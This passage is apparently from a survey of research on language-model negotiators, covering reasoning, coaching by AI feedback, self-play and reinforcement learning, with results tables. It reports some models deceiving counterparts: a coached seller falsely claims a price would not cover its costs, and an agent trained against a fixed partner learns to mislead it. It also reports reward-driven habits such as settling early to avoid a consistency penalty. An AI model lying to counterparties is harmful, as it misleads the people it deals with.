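| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

The first four models improved substantially in all three languages, though reasoning roughly quadrupled GPT-5's costs. Nemotron hardly benefited. Llama got worse, but its "on" version is a separate model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gains also varied by game. In English, Claude 4's score rose from 26.2 to 83.8 in the balloon game but only from 90.1 to 94.4 in item splitting, where it had little room to improve.

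These scores combine the quality of the result with the share of games that the models completed within the rules, so they are not agreement rates, and some of the gain may come from fewer formatting errors. The games also have numerical values and a best result, so reasoning can help a player find a better package. Andric's agents had no such calculation to do and little to lose from failing to agree.

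Sarker and colleagues ran their voting talks on two models with and without reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison. Some agreements gave a party less than its own minimum. The last column excludes these agreements and is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Reasoning | Projects agreed | Agreements below a party's minimum | Projects with a valid agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
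| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |

Reasoning lowered both models' raw agreement rates but raised their rates of valid agreement, with a large increase for GPT-5.4 Mini. Fewer agreements can therefore mean better bargaining if the lost agreements are deals that a party should have refused.

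### Greedy parties in a six-party game

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated a 2024 experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues with newer models. Six parties negotiate five issues of a construction project over 24 rounds. Each party scores deals privately and has a minimum acceptable score. The lead party then proposes a final deal, which succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the lead party and one other party with a veto. Of 720 possible deals, 55 would succeed and 12 meet all six minimums.

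By default, the prompts tell agents to cooperate and prioritise reaching a deal. Other versions tell one or more parties to maximise their own score. The table shows how often the final deal succeeded. The GPT-4 figures come from the original experiment.

| Greedy parties | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| One party without a veto | 80% | 95% | 57% |
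| The lead party | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| Two parties allied with the lead | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| All six | 50% | 15% | 26% |

Success fell most consistently when the lead party, which has a veto and makes the final proposal, was greedy. When all six parties were greedy, Qwen and GPT-4 rarely succeeded, but GPT-4o mini did almost as well as with six cooperative parties. One greedy party without a veto can do less harm, because a deal can pass without satisfying one of the parties. That doesn't explain why the two newer models succeeded more often with such a party than without one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may concede earlier when they face a greedy one.

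With 20 games per setting, some of these differences may be chance. Qwen's rise from 85 to 95 per cent is a difference of only two games. GPT-4o mini's rise from 55 to 95 per cent with two greedy parties is harder to attribute to chance, but this model was also very sensitive to its instructions. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues varied whether the prompt asked agents to review earlier deals, infer the others' preferences, consider candidate deals and plan ahead. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 5 per cent when they left out only the request to infer the others' preferences and 65 per cent when they left out all four requests. Qwen's stayed between 80 and 95 per cent throughout.

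## Negotiators that improve from AI feedback and from their own games

A model can become a better negotiator without a human teacher. It can read advice on its earlier negotiations, which changes its prompt but not its weights, or researchers can retrain it on the games in which it did well. Much of the work on advice goes back to *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), in which two models haggled over the price of a balloon while a third coached one of them.

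### One cycle of coaching

The seller always opens by asking for $20, and the buyer always replies by asking whether the seller would accept $10. Fu and colleagues instruct the seller to sell high and the buyer to buy low, and they describe no cost or budget that would make a price unprofitable. A separate model, the moderator, reads the latest messages and decides whether the two have reached a deal. Fu and colleagues call each complete negotiation a round.

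In one example, Claude Instant sells to GPT-3.5 Turbo:

1. The buyer raises its offer to $15 and asks for the lowest price. The seller names $18 but then accepts $16.
2. Another copy of Claude Instant, the critic, reads the conversation and gives the seller three suggestions: stress how special the balloon is, build rapport, and be willing to walk away.
3. The seller promises to follow the advice and to get more than $16 next time.
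4. Fu and colleagues erase the buyer's record of the game. The seller keeps its own record and the advice in its prompt.
5. In the new negotiation, the seller describes the balloon as the work of expert artisans and refuses $15 because that would not cover its costs. It insists on at least $17, and the buyer pays.

The seller had sold the same balloon for $16 one round earlier. A buyer that remembered this could have challenged the claim.

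### Prices before and after advice

The table shows the average price that three sellers got from a GPT-3.5 Turbo buyer, over 500 games.

| Seller | No advice | Advice from the critic | Human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that advice from a model can be as good as advice from people, and much easier to produce in bulk. But the human advice consisted of three tips drawn at random from a list of ten, regardless of what had happened in the game. If these tips work as well as advice from a critic that has read the conversation, the critic's analysis may add little. The seller may gain from any encouragement to bargain harder, or simply from trying to beat its last price. Showing the seller the old conversation and the price to beat,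 without any advice, would test this.

Buyers were harder to improve. Advice lowered the average price by only $0.20 when Claude Instant was buying and $0.50 when GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but by $1.20 for Claude 1.3 and $3.00 for GPT-4. Fu and colleagues report that the two weaker models gained $1.00 and $1.70 as sellers, which doesn't match the table. The exact gains are uncertain, but by either set of figures these two models improved more as sellers.

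Two other models of the time could not use advice. Cohere's model, playing the seller, turned down $10 and then accepted $8, and AI21's Jurassic-2 kept its old strategy.

### Better prices and broken deals

Fu and colleagues also ran 200 series of five rounds, with new advice after each round. Most models stopped improving after about three rounds. Claude Instant improved only once as a seller and never as a buyer, while GPT-4 improved throughout. The task gets harder each round because the model has to improve on the previous round's price.

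Sellers that got better prices also closed fewer deals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the seller's cost, since

expected profit = deal rate × (price − cost).

Without a stated cost for the balloon, a higher average price doesn't show that the seller did better overall. If the balloon cost $10, raising the price from $16 to $17 increases the profit per sale from $6 to $7, so the seller comes out ahead only if it keeps at least 86 per cent of its deals. If it cost $14, the profit rises from $2 to $3, and keeping 67 per cent is enough.

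GPT-4 had the best combination of price and deal rate. Both GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote longer messages after each round of advice, but Claude 1.3 got worse results than GPT-4 despite writing more.

### What the rival's lost memory rules out

Only the coached model plays a repeated game here. Its rival has no memory of earlier rounds and can't use past prices to predict the next one, so no convention can form, however long the series. The coached model is learning to bargain with an opponent that never changes.

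In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain over a price 20 times in a row, with both able to see all their earlier negotiations. Liu and colleagues tried 49 combinations of seven prompts, such as "cunning" and "tit-for-tat". In most of them, one side's average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

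Liu and colleagues regard this as a failure to adapt, but it could also be a convention. Once two players reliably close their deals, one can earn more only if the other earns less, so they can't both keep improving. A pair that settles on a price early and keeps to it would have equally flat rewards. Prices that varied less from deal to deal as the series went on would suggest a convention.

To address this, Liu and colleagues have the agent draft several candidate moves at each turn. A model that imitates the opponent's past behaviour plays out the rest of the negotiation for each candidate, and the agent uses the one with the best simulated result. They report that this produced significant improvement over repeated play. They also prove that no fixed strategy is best against every opponent in their games. For example, an opponent might concede only after one particular message. This example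 is contrived, but none of their seven prompts was consistently best either.

### The same advice in a used-car sale

In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) tested Fu and colleagues' method in a business-school exercise about a used Honda. The seller can get $12,500 from a dealer, and the buyer can get another car for $13,500, so the surplus is $1,000. The average price was $12,984 in 100 negotiations without advice and $12,788 in another 100 where the buyer received advice (p = .038).

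The difference is 1.5 per cent of the price but a fifth of the surplus, and at these averages it raises the buyer's share from 52 to 71 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, since a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the reported figures runs from about $10 to $380.

If every price lay between the two limits, the standard deviation of prices could hardly exceed $500, but Shea and colleagues report $554 without advice and $749 with it. Unless these figures are wrong, some models accepted prices worse than their alternative. The lower average and wider spread with advice suggest that more sellers accepted less than $12,500. Part of the buyers' gain may then come from sellers' mistakes, like the loss-making deals that weaker models accepted in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations.

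The same kind of advice did not help people. After negotiating for the car, 129 people received the advice and then negotiated a summer sublet, where they did no better than people who had received none. Shea and colleagues suggest that useful feedback differs between models and people. The difference in tasks may also explain the result, since people had to apply the advice to a new situation, while the models repeated the same sale with access to the earlier conversation. Advice based on instructors' own criteria did help people with the sublet, so it was possible to improve at that task.

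### Retraining on the better half of the games

In self-play training, both sides change together, so two copies of a model can develop habits that suit each other. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through self-play on Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. They talk, and then each privately claims some of the items. If the claims don't add up exactly to the collection, both get nothing. They therefore get nothing if a hat goes unclaimed or if both claim it, whereas in the demand game they get nothing only if they claim too much.

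Liao and colleagues varied how much a player cares about the other's score. If a player's own items are worth *X* and the other's are worth *Y*, its reward is

*R* = *X* + λ*Y*.

With λ = 0, each player cares only about its own items, a setting Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With λ = 1, both want the highest combined score, and with λ = −1, each wants to beat the other. Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls, which the first player values at 1, 3 and 1 points each and the second at 4, 0 and 2.

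| First player takes | Item values | Rewards, λ = 0 | Rewards, λ = 1 | Rewards, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hats | 6 and 10 | 6 and 10 | 16 and 16 | −4 and 4 |
| Both hats and two balls | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 | 14 and 14 | 2 and −2 |
| No agreement | | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the strictly competitive game (λ = −1), any deal that puts one player ahead leaves the other below zero, which is worse than no deal. An equal deal is no better for either player than no deal. The game therefore has no surplus, and failing to agree isn't necessarily a mistake.

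For training, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself. Each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's side. Liao and colleagues kept the transcripts with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process up to ten times.

At first, this filter mainly separates agreements from failures. The untrained model averaged 0.4 points in the semi-competitive game because it agreed with its copy in only 6.8 per cent of games, so a transcript with a single point passed. Once the average approaches 6, only the transcript of the player who scored 8 passes when a game ends 8 to 5. The filter then favours larger demands, provided that a partner accepted them.

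### Scores and demands after training

Liao and colleagues tested the models against copies of themselves and, in 1,175 games, against paid online participants. In the table, an agreement is efficient if neither player could have gained without the other losing. The last column is calculated from the published rates of agreements and efficient outcomes.

| Game and partner | Average score | Games with agreement | Efficient agreements |
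|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 32% → 48% |
| Semi-competitive, people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 67% → 64% |
| Cooperative, copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 85% → 98% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 50% → 59% |

The cooperative score with people is a peak reached before the tenth iteration, while the percentages come from the tenth. Untrained GPT-4, playing with a copy of itself, scored 4.3 in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative one. The highest possible averages are 7.5 and 15, respectively.

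Most of the improvement comes from reaching more agreements. In semi-competitive self-play, an agreement was worth roughly 6 points per player both before and after training. In the games with people, scores rose during training (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation fell to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues left out games without agreement. They attribute the gains to models following the rules and no longer inventing items. The share of messages that contradicted the game, the player's own values or an earlier agreement fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the semi-competitive game.

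The models show little sign of having learned to demand more. Liao and colleagues don't report how the points were divided, and self-play averages can't show the division. But the models didn't earn more per agreement with people, which they should have done if they had learned to secure a larger share.

A small amount of human data helped nearly as much as ten iterations of self-play. After fine-tuning on 300 successful games between people, the model scored 5.3 with a copy of itself and 4.8 with people. Two iterations of self-play then raised these scores to 6.2 and 5.7. When the starting data came from GPT-4 instead, the score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two iterations but fell to 3.6 after the third.

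### A rule that works only between copies

Under strict competition, the model learned to agree with a copy of itself more often but still failed to agree with others. Liao and colleagues found that it had started to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own.

Suppose two copies agree that the first takes both hats and the second takes the book and three balls. The first then submits the book and three balls, and the second submits the hats. The claims add up to the whole collection, so the program accepts them, although each player gets what it agreed to leave for the other. If a person replaces the second copy and submits the book and three balls as agreed, both players have claimed the same items and neither has claimed the hats, so both get nothing. In early tests with people, about 95 per cent of games failed.

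The copies' rule is close to a convention in Lewis's sense. Liao and colleagues attribute it to the early games, which produced so few agreements that the filter had few examples to choose from, and some of those had inverted claims. Copies of a model can therefore agree often in self-play by following a private rule that is useless with anyone else. Some of the failures with people may have had another cause, since a player in this game gains nothing by agreeing.

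Researchers can also reward the division they want, as Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, did for the seller in the used-car exercise. They used self-play to train a model that scores possible offers, with a reward based on the smaller of the two parties' gains. They also assumed that a gain of less than $100 is not worth a deal to either side. The seller's reward is then 400 at the midpoint price of $13,000 and 200 at $13,200. At $12,800 it is −200, because the seller gets less than half. The seller therefore aims for the midpoint but prefers a price above it to one equally far below. Shea and Yu report more equal outcomes than with several other methods.

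### Feedback for models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models can gain from feedback without losing deals. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, guided buyers with a score instead of a critic's tips:

score = 1.01 × share of the surplus + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match with the desired product.

The score measures the price reduction as a share of the largest reduction that the seller's cost allows. Its weights come from 180 people's choices between pairs of negotiations. A buyer must estimate the seller's cost to use the score. In one example, a camera has an asking price of $550 and is worth $500 to the buyer, who guesses that it cost the seller $400. A price of $450 would then give the buyer half of the $100 surplus and two-thirds of the possible $150 reduction.

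The table shows the average score of six buyers, each facing a DeepSeek V3.2 seller, with an ordinary prompt and with this guidance.

| Buyer | One product, ordinary | One product, guided | Several products, ordinary | Several products, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.85 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
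| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.41 |

The average deal rate stayed at about 96 per cent with one product and rose from 92 to 96 per cent with several. Unlike Fu and colleagues' players, the buyers didn't risk losing their deals, possibly because buying exactly the right product earns 1.10 points at any price and a buyer who walks away gives up those points. The guidance also mentions the quantity that the table measures, so some improvement is unsurprising, though Oh and colleagues report that deal rates, prices and profits support the same conclusion.

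*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes the gains from prompting as limited by the underlying model's strategic reasoning. The table fits this view, since the two gpt-oss models scored lower with guidance than every other model did without it. Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred. The fine-tuned model scored 1.46 with several products and 1.33 with one, which was no better than the ordinary prompt had done with one product.

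Agents can also learn from what happens after a deal. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated trade between six countries, in which an exporter may lack the capacity to deliver all it promised. The paper's agent drew lessons from the trade that actually took place and carried them through 20 episodes. Its score on an index of economic health rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that carried nothing forward reached 65.2. These figures come from only three series of episodes. In a separate comparison, an agent with a simple prompt reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but scored only 57.1, so here too the agreement rate was a poor measure of success.

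Other researchers have gone back to changing the model's weights, now rewarding the model directly for the surplus it wins. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4.

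## Reinforcement learning on item splitting

Liao and colleagues kept the games in which their model did better than average and discarded the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses the bad games, making a model more likely to repeat moves that did well and less likely to repeat those that did badly. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied it to games in which two players split items over ten rounds. Standard reinforcement learning made the models greedy, but a modified version usually produced agents that reciprocate.

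### Learning from a group of games

The standard method here is multi-agent GRPO, a version of group relative policy optimisation for several players:

1. The program fixes the random events of a game, such as how much each player values the items.
2. Two copies of the model play this game *K* times. The games still differ, because a model chooses its words partly at random.
3. For every round, the program adds up the points a player earns from that round to the end of the game, giving later points slightly less weight. This sum is the return.
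4. It subtracts the average return at the same round in the other *K* − 1 games. The difference is the advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the words it used in turns with a positive advantage, and less likely to produce those from turns with a negative one.

Suppose a player earns 30, 40, 50 and 60 points in four such games. The worst game has an advantage of −20, because the other three average 50, and the best has an advantage of +20, because the other three average 40. This comparison removes much of the luck, since a player who happens to value the items highly scores well in all four games and gets no credit for it.

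Each player's advantage depends only on its own points. Since the return includes later rounds, the method can penalize a greedy demand in round three for points lost in round four, but only if the partner retaliates.

### Ten coins and a ration

In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both demand coins at the same time. The program reveals both hands and demands before the next round, so a player can tell whether its partner lied.

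If the demands exceed the supply, the players get a ration in proportion to what they demanded. With *q* coins and demands of *p*<sub>a</sub> and *p*<sub>b</sub>, player *a* receives

*q* × *p*<sub>a</sub> / max(*q*, *p*<sub>a</sub> + *p*<sub>b</sub>).

| High valuer demands | Low valuer demands | Coins | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 50 and 5 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 50 and 5 | 27.5 |
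| 10 | 5 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 66.7 and 3.3 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 50.0 |

The reported payoffs match this arithmetic. Agents trained to maximise their own points averaged 27.5 with a copy of themselves, exactly what two players get if both demand everything. Agents trained to maximise the pair's combined points averaged 49.9, so the high valuer was getting nearly all of the coins. The best convention therefore gives the high valuer everything in each round, which is still fair over time because each player can expect to be the high valuer half of the time.

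High demands are much safer under this rule than in the demand game, where both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. Here, a higher demand never brings a player fewer coins in the same round, whatever the partner demands. If the partner demands ten coins, a player gets five by also demanding ten, but only 3.3 by demanding five. If the partner demands five, a demand of ten brings 6.7 coins, where it would bring none in the demand game.

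A single round is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a demand game. A low valuer who demands everything instead of nothing gains 5 points, while its partner loses 50. An equal split is no longer an equilibrium of the last round, since either player can get more by raising its demand.

Piche and colleagues chose the ration partly so that players would learn something from every round. This avoids the problem Liao and colleagues had at the start of training, when nearly all games ended at zero. But because of the ration, greedy behaviour here doesn't show that the same training would produce greedy demands in a demand game.

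### Three kinds of item without conversation

Split No-Comm uses the same ration but has no messages. The players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and both can see what the items are worth to each player. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player. The players value at least one kind differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both.

These conditions mean that one hat, one book and one ball together are worth either 12 or 21 points to each player. If both demand everything, each gets five of every item, worth 60 or 105 points. The average is 82.5, again what the greedy agents earned. If each item goes to the player who values it more, and the players evenly split any they value equally, each earns 105 or 150 points, an average of 127.5.

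Greedy agents therefore end up splitting every item equally. Two agents that each demand everything would receive the same shares as two that always propose halves, so researchers need to record demands as well as allocations.

### Greed in three model families

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All of them drifted to the greedy payoff in both splitting games and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than two players who always defect would earn against each other. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would before their payoffs fell, while Llama and Gemma started with poor payoffs and moved directly to the greedy payoff.

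In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands truthfully and then both demanded all ten coins. They were probably honest because lying gained them nothing against a partner that would demand everything regardless of what it heard. Honest messages are therefore weak evidence of cooperation. Lying can help against a partner that acts on what it hears, and a model trained against a fixed partner of this kind learned to mislead it.

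Retaliation could easily make greed unprofitable. In a cooperating pair, a low valuer gains 5 points by demanding everything. If its partner then demands everything in the next round, the low valuer can expect to lose at least 22.5 points. But if the partner does not retaliate reliably, greed brings a small gain and no later loss, so training reinforces it in both copies. Once both always demand everything, neither can gain by asking for less.

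### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

To avoid this outcome, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had developed for small neural networks. It replaces player 1's advantage in round *t* with

*A*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + βγ *A*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) × Σ γ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A*<sub>1</sub>(*k*),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the two players' advantages. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. If β is zero, the formula reduces to multi-agent GRPO.

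The sum measures how well player 1 has done so far. The added term reinforces turns that help the partner when the sum is positive and turns that hurt the partner when it is negative. Because recent rounds count for more, a partner that starts cooperating again can regain player 1's cooperation.

Suppose a low valuer leaves all ten coins to its partner, instead of both players demanding everything. It gives up 5 points and the partner gains 50. Training divides points by 100, so if nothing else changes, the advantages are about −0.05 and +0.5. The settings for this game are β = 2 and γ = 0.96. If the low valuer had an advantage of +0.2 in the previous round, the added term is

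2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18.

The total is +0.13, so the model becomes more likely to leave the coins to its partner. If the earlier advantage was −0.2, the total is −0.23 and the model becomes less likely to do so.

This kind of generosity has a selfish purpose. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever earns it more. A generous response to a cooperative move therefore gives the partner more reason to repeat that move, which benefits the player.

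If β, the strength of the term, is too small, the agents become greedy again, and if it is too large, they can exploit the formula by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value in each game that reliably moved training away from greed. Training also requires both players' points, which separate companies might not want to share, but the finished agent plays without seeing its partner's points.

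### What the trained agents earned

The table shows average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B agents, over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy players are fixed programs. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so its cooperative and greedy players are models trained on combined and individual points, respectively. The cooperative pair's score in Split No-Comm follows from the rules.

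| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperative | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

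Agents trained on combined points are the best partners for each other but the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose some efficiency when playing copies of themselves but lose very little to a greedy partner. In Split No-Comm, a player who cooperates in the first round and then demands everything for nine rounds would average 81.1 to a greedy partner's 88.4, which is close to the reported result.

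Sample games show retaliation and forgiveness. In one, the partner demanded too much in round two, the trained agent retaliated in rounds three and four, and both then went back to cooperating. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce comparable cooperation in the splitting games.

In each splitting game, training failed in two of the eight runs and left the agents greedy, so the averages represent few of the agents. Assuming that the failed runs earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, or about 93 per cent of the maximum in both games. The averages for all eight runs were 86 and 83 per cent.

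The failed runs also explain some of the exploitation of cooperative partners. Tit-for-tat never exploits a partner who always cooperates, yet in Split No-Comm the trained agents earned 134.0 points to such a partner's 102.7. Six fully cooperative runs and two greedy ones would average about 131 points for the agent and 113 for the partner, a smaller gap, so some of the successful agents probably exploited the partner too.

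These tests never paired agents from different runs. Liao and colleagues' copies had developed a rule that failed with people, so it would be worth pairing agents that learned to reciprocate in separate runs. The agents in Split No-Comm succeeded with the fixed cooperative program, which suggests that they don't depend on an entirely private rule. In Trust-and-Split, agents from different runs might still interpret messages differently.

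### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retrained the agent, with three runs for each removal. The parts included a store of earlier versions of the agent, which serve as the partner in half of the training games, and the comparison between games with the same random events. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1.

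| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Without earlier versions of themselves as partners, the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm, with almost no variation between runs. Since the full method fails in about a quarter of runs, three failures in a row would be unlikely by chance. Removing the earlier versions made no visible difference in Trust-and-Split.

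Without the group comparison, the agents in Trust-and-Split earned about as little as greedy ones, but Piche and colleagues report that these agents hardly learned anything and stayed close to the untrained model. A low payoff alone therefore doesn't show that training has made a model greedy.

Technical problems may also have contributed to the full method's failures. In the poor runs, the program that generated the games and the one that updated the weights began to assign different probabilities to the same words. This led to bad updates, and the agents increasingly broke the required format. When Piche and colleagues applied the method to Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Different settings might have prevented this, but so far the method has succeeded with only one model family.

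### Price bargaining and what the reward leaves out

In price bargaining, researchers usually train one side against a fixed partner, so the two sides cannot develop a convention together. The results still show that a model's habits depend closely on the reward. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over consumer goods, first by imitating negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then with GRPO against GPT-4.1. The buyer and seller each had a private price limit, and in about a third of cases no price suited both.

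The table covers cases in which a profitable deal was possible, with GPT-4.1 as the partner. Arrows run from the untrained model to the model after imitation, then after reinforcement learning. The last column is the product of the other two, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model and role | Deal rate | Share of surplus in deals | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
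| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better prices, which usually lost them some deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of this change. The researchers attribute the reversal to the reward, which gives nothing for walking away and so encourages a model to close deals. This explanation fits the 14B seller, which had been losing half of its deals and earned more after reinforcement learning.

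It doesn't explain the other three cases. The last column gives the share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. Reinforcement learning lowered this share by 11 to 21 percentage points in these cases, even though it was part of the reward. The rest of the reward may have mattered more, since correct tool use and consistent offers could earn up to 1.5 points and the surplus at most 1. One consistency rule penalised accepting an offer worse than one the model had already refused. Accepting early leaves fewer opportunities to break this rule, so the model may have learned to settle quickly.

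The reward also failed to discourage bad deals, because its surplus component was zero whether a model accepted a loss-making price or walked away. The models were tested with o3-mini, a partner they had not met in training. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B seller still sold at a loss in 4 per cent of cases before training, 0.25 per cent after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25 per cent.

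A direct penalty can prevent this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer whose reward was its share of the surplus for a deal, zero for an impasse and −1 for offering more than its budget. It exceeded its budget in 10.4 per cent of test negotiations before training and 0.1 per cent afterwards. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a similar penalty for a seller that accepts less than its cost.

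The buyer's strategy changed several times during training. Over the first 12 iterations, it learned to open with much lower offers. It then bargained so hard that the seller often walked away, and between iterations 20 and 30 it raised its opening offers to recover those deals. Later it lowered them again but kept its deal rate near 90 per cent. In one test with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid the full $56, while the trained buyer offered $10, then $25, and bought the item for $30.

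The researchers attribute the later gains to persuasion. But the seller was a fixed copy of the untrained model, so the buyer may instead have learned which sequence of offers this seller accepts. Repeating the same offers with neutral messages would distinguish between the two explanations.

The trained buyer kept part of its advantage against a different seller. Against the seller it had trained with, its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.4 as the buyer averaged 0.18, but the trained buyer closed only 75 per cent of possible deals, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer's reported share of the surplus per deal in that test is also 0.41. Failed negotiations should make the average reward lower than the share, so at least one of these figures is doubtful.

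### Model size, training speed and unfamiliar buyers

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used GRPO to train seller models of four sizes on contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers and were tested against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A deal scores between 0 and 1 by how good the contract is for the seller, and an impasse scores −0.3, so even the worst contract beats no deal. In price bargaining, by contrast, a seller should sometimes walk away.

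The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The table gives average scores, some calculated from reported differences. Training at the standard rate ran for nearly twice as many steps.

| Seller's size | Untrained | Standard rate | Triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
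| 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The smallest model appears unable to learn at the standard learning rate, but it clearly improves when the rate is tripled. As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.52 and 0.50, about the same as the trained 4.5-billion-parameter model. The 12-billion-parameter model matched them even before training. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and a method that fails in a quarter of runs, as Advantage Alignment did, could look reliable or useless if run only once.

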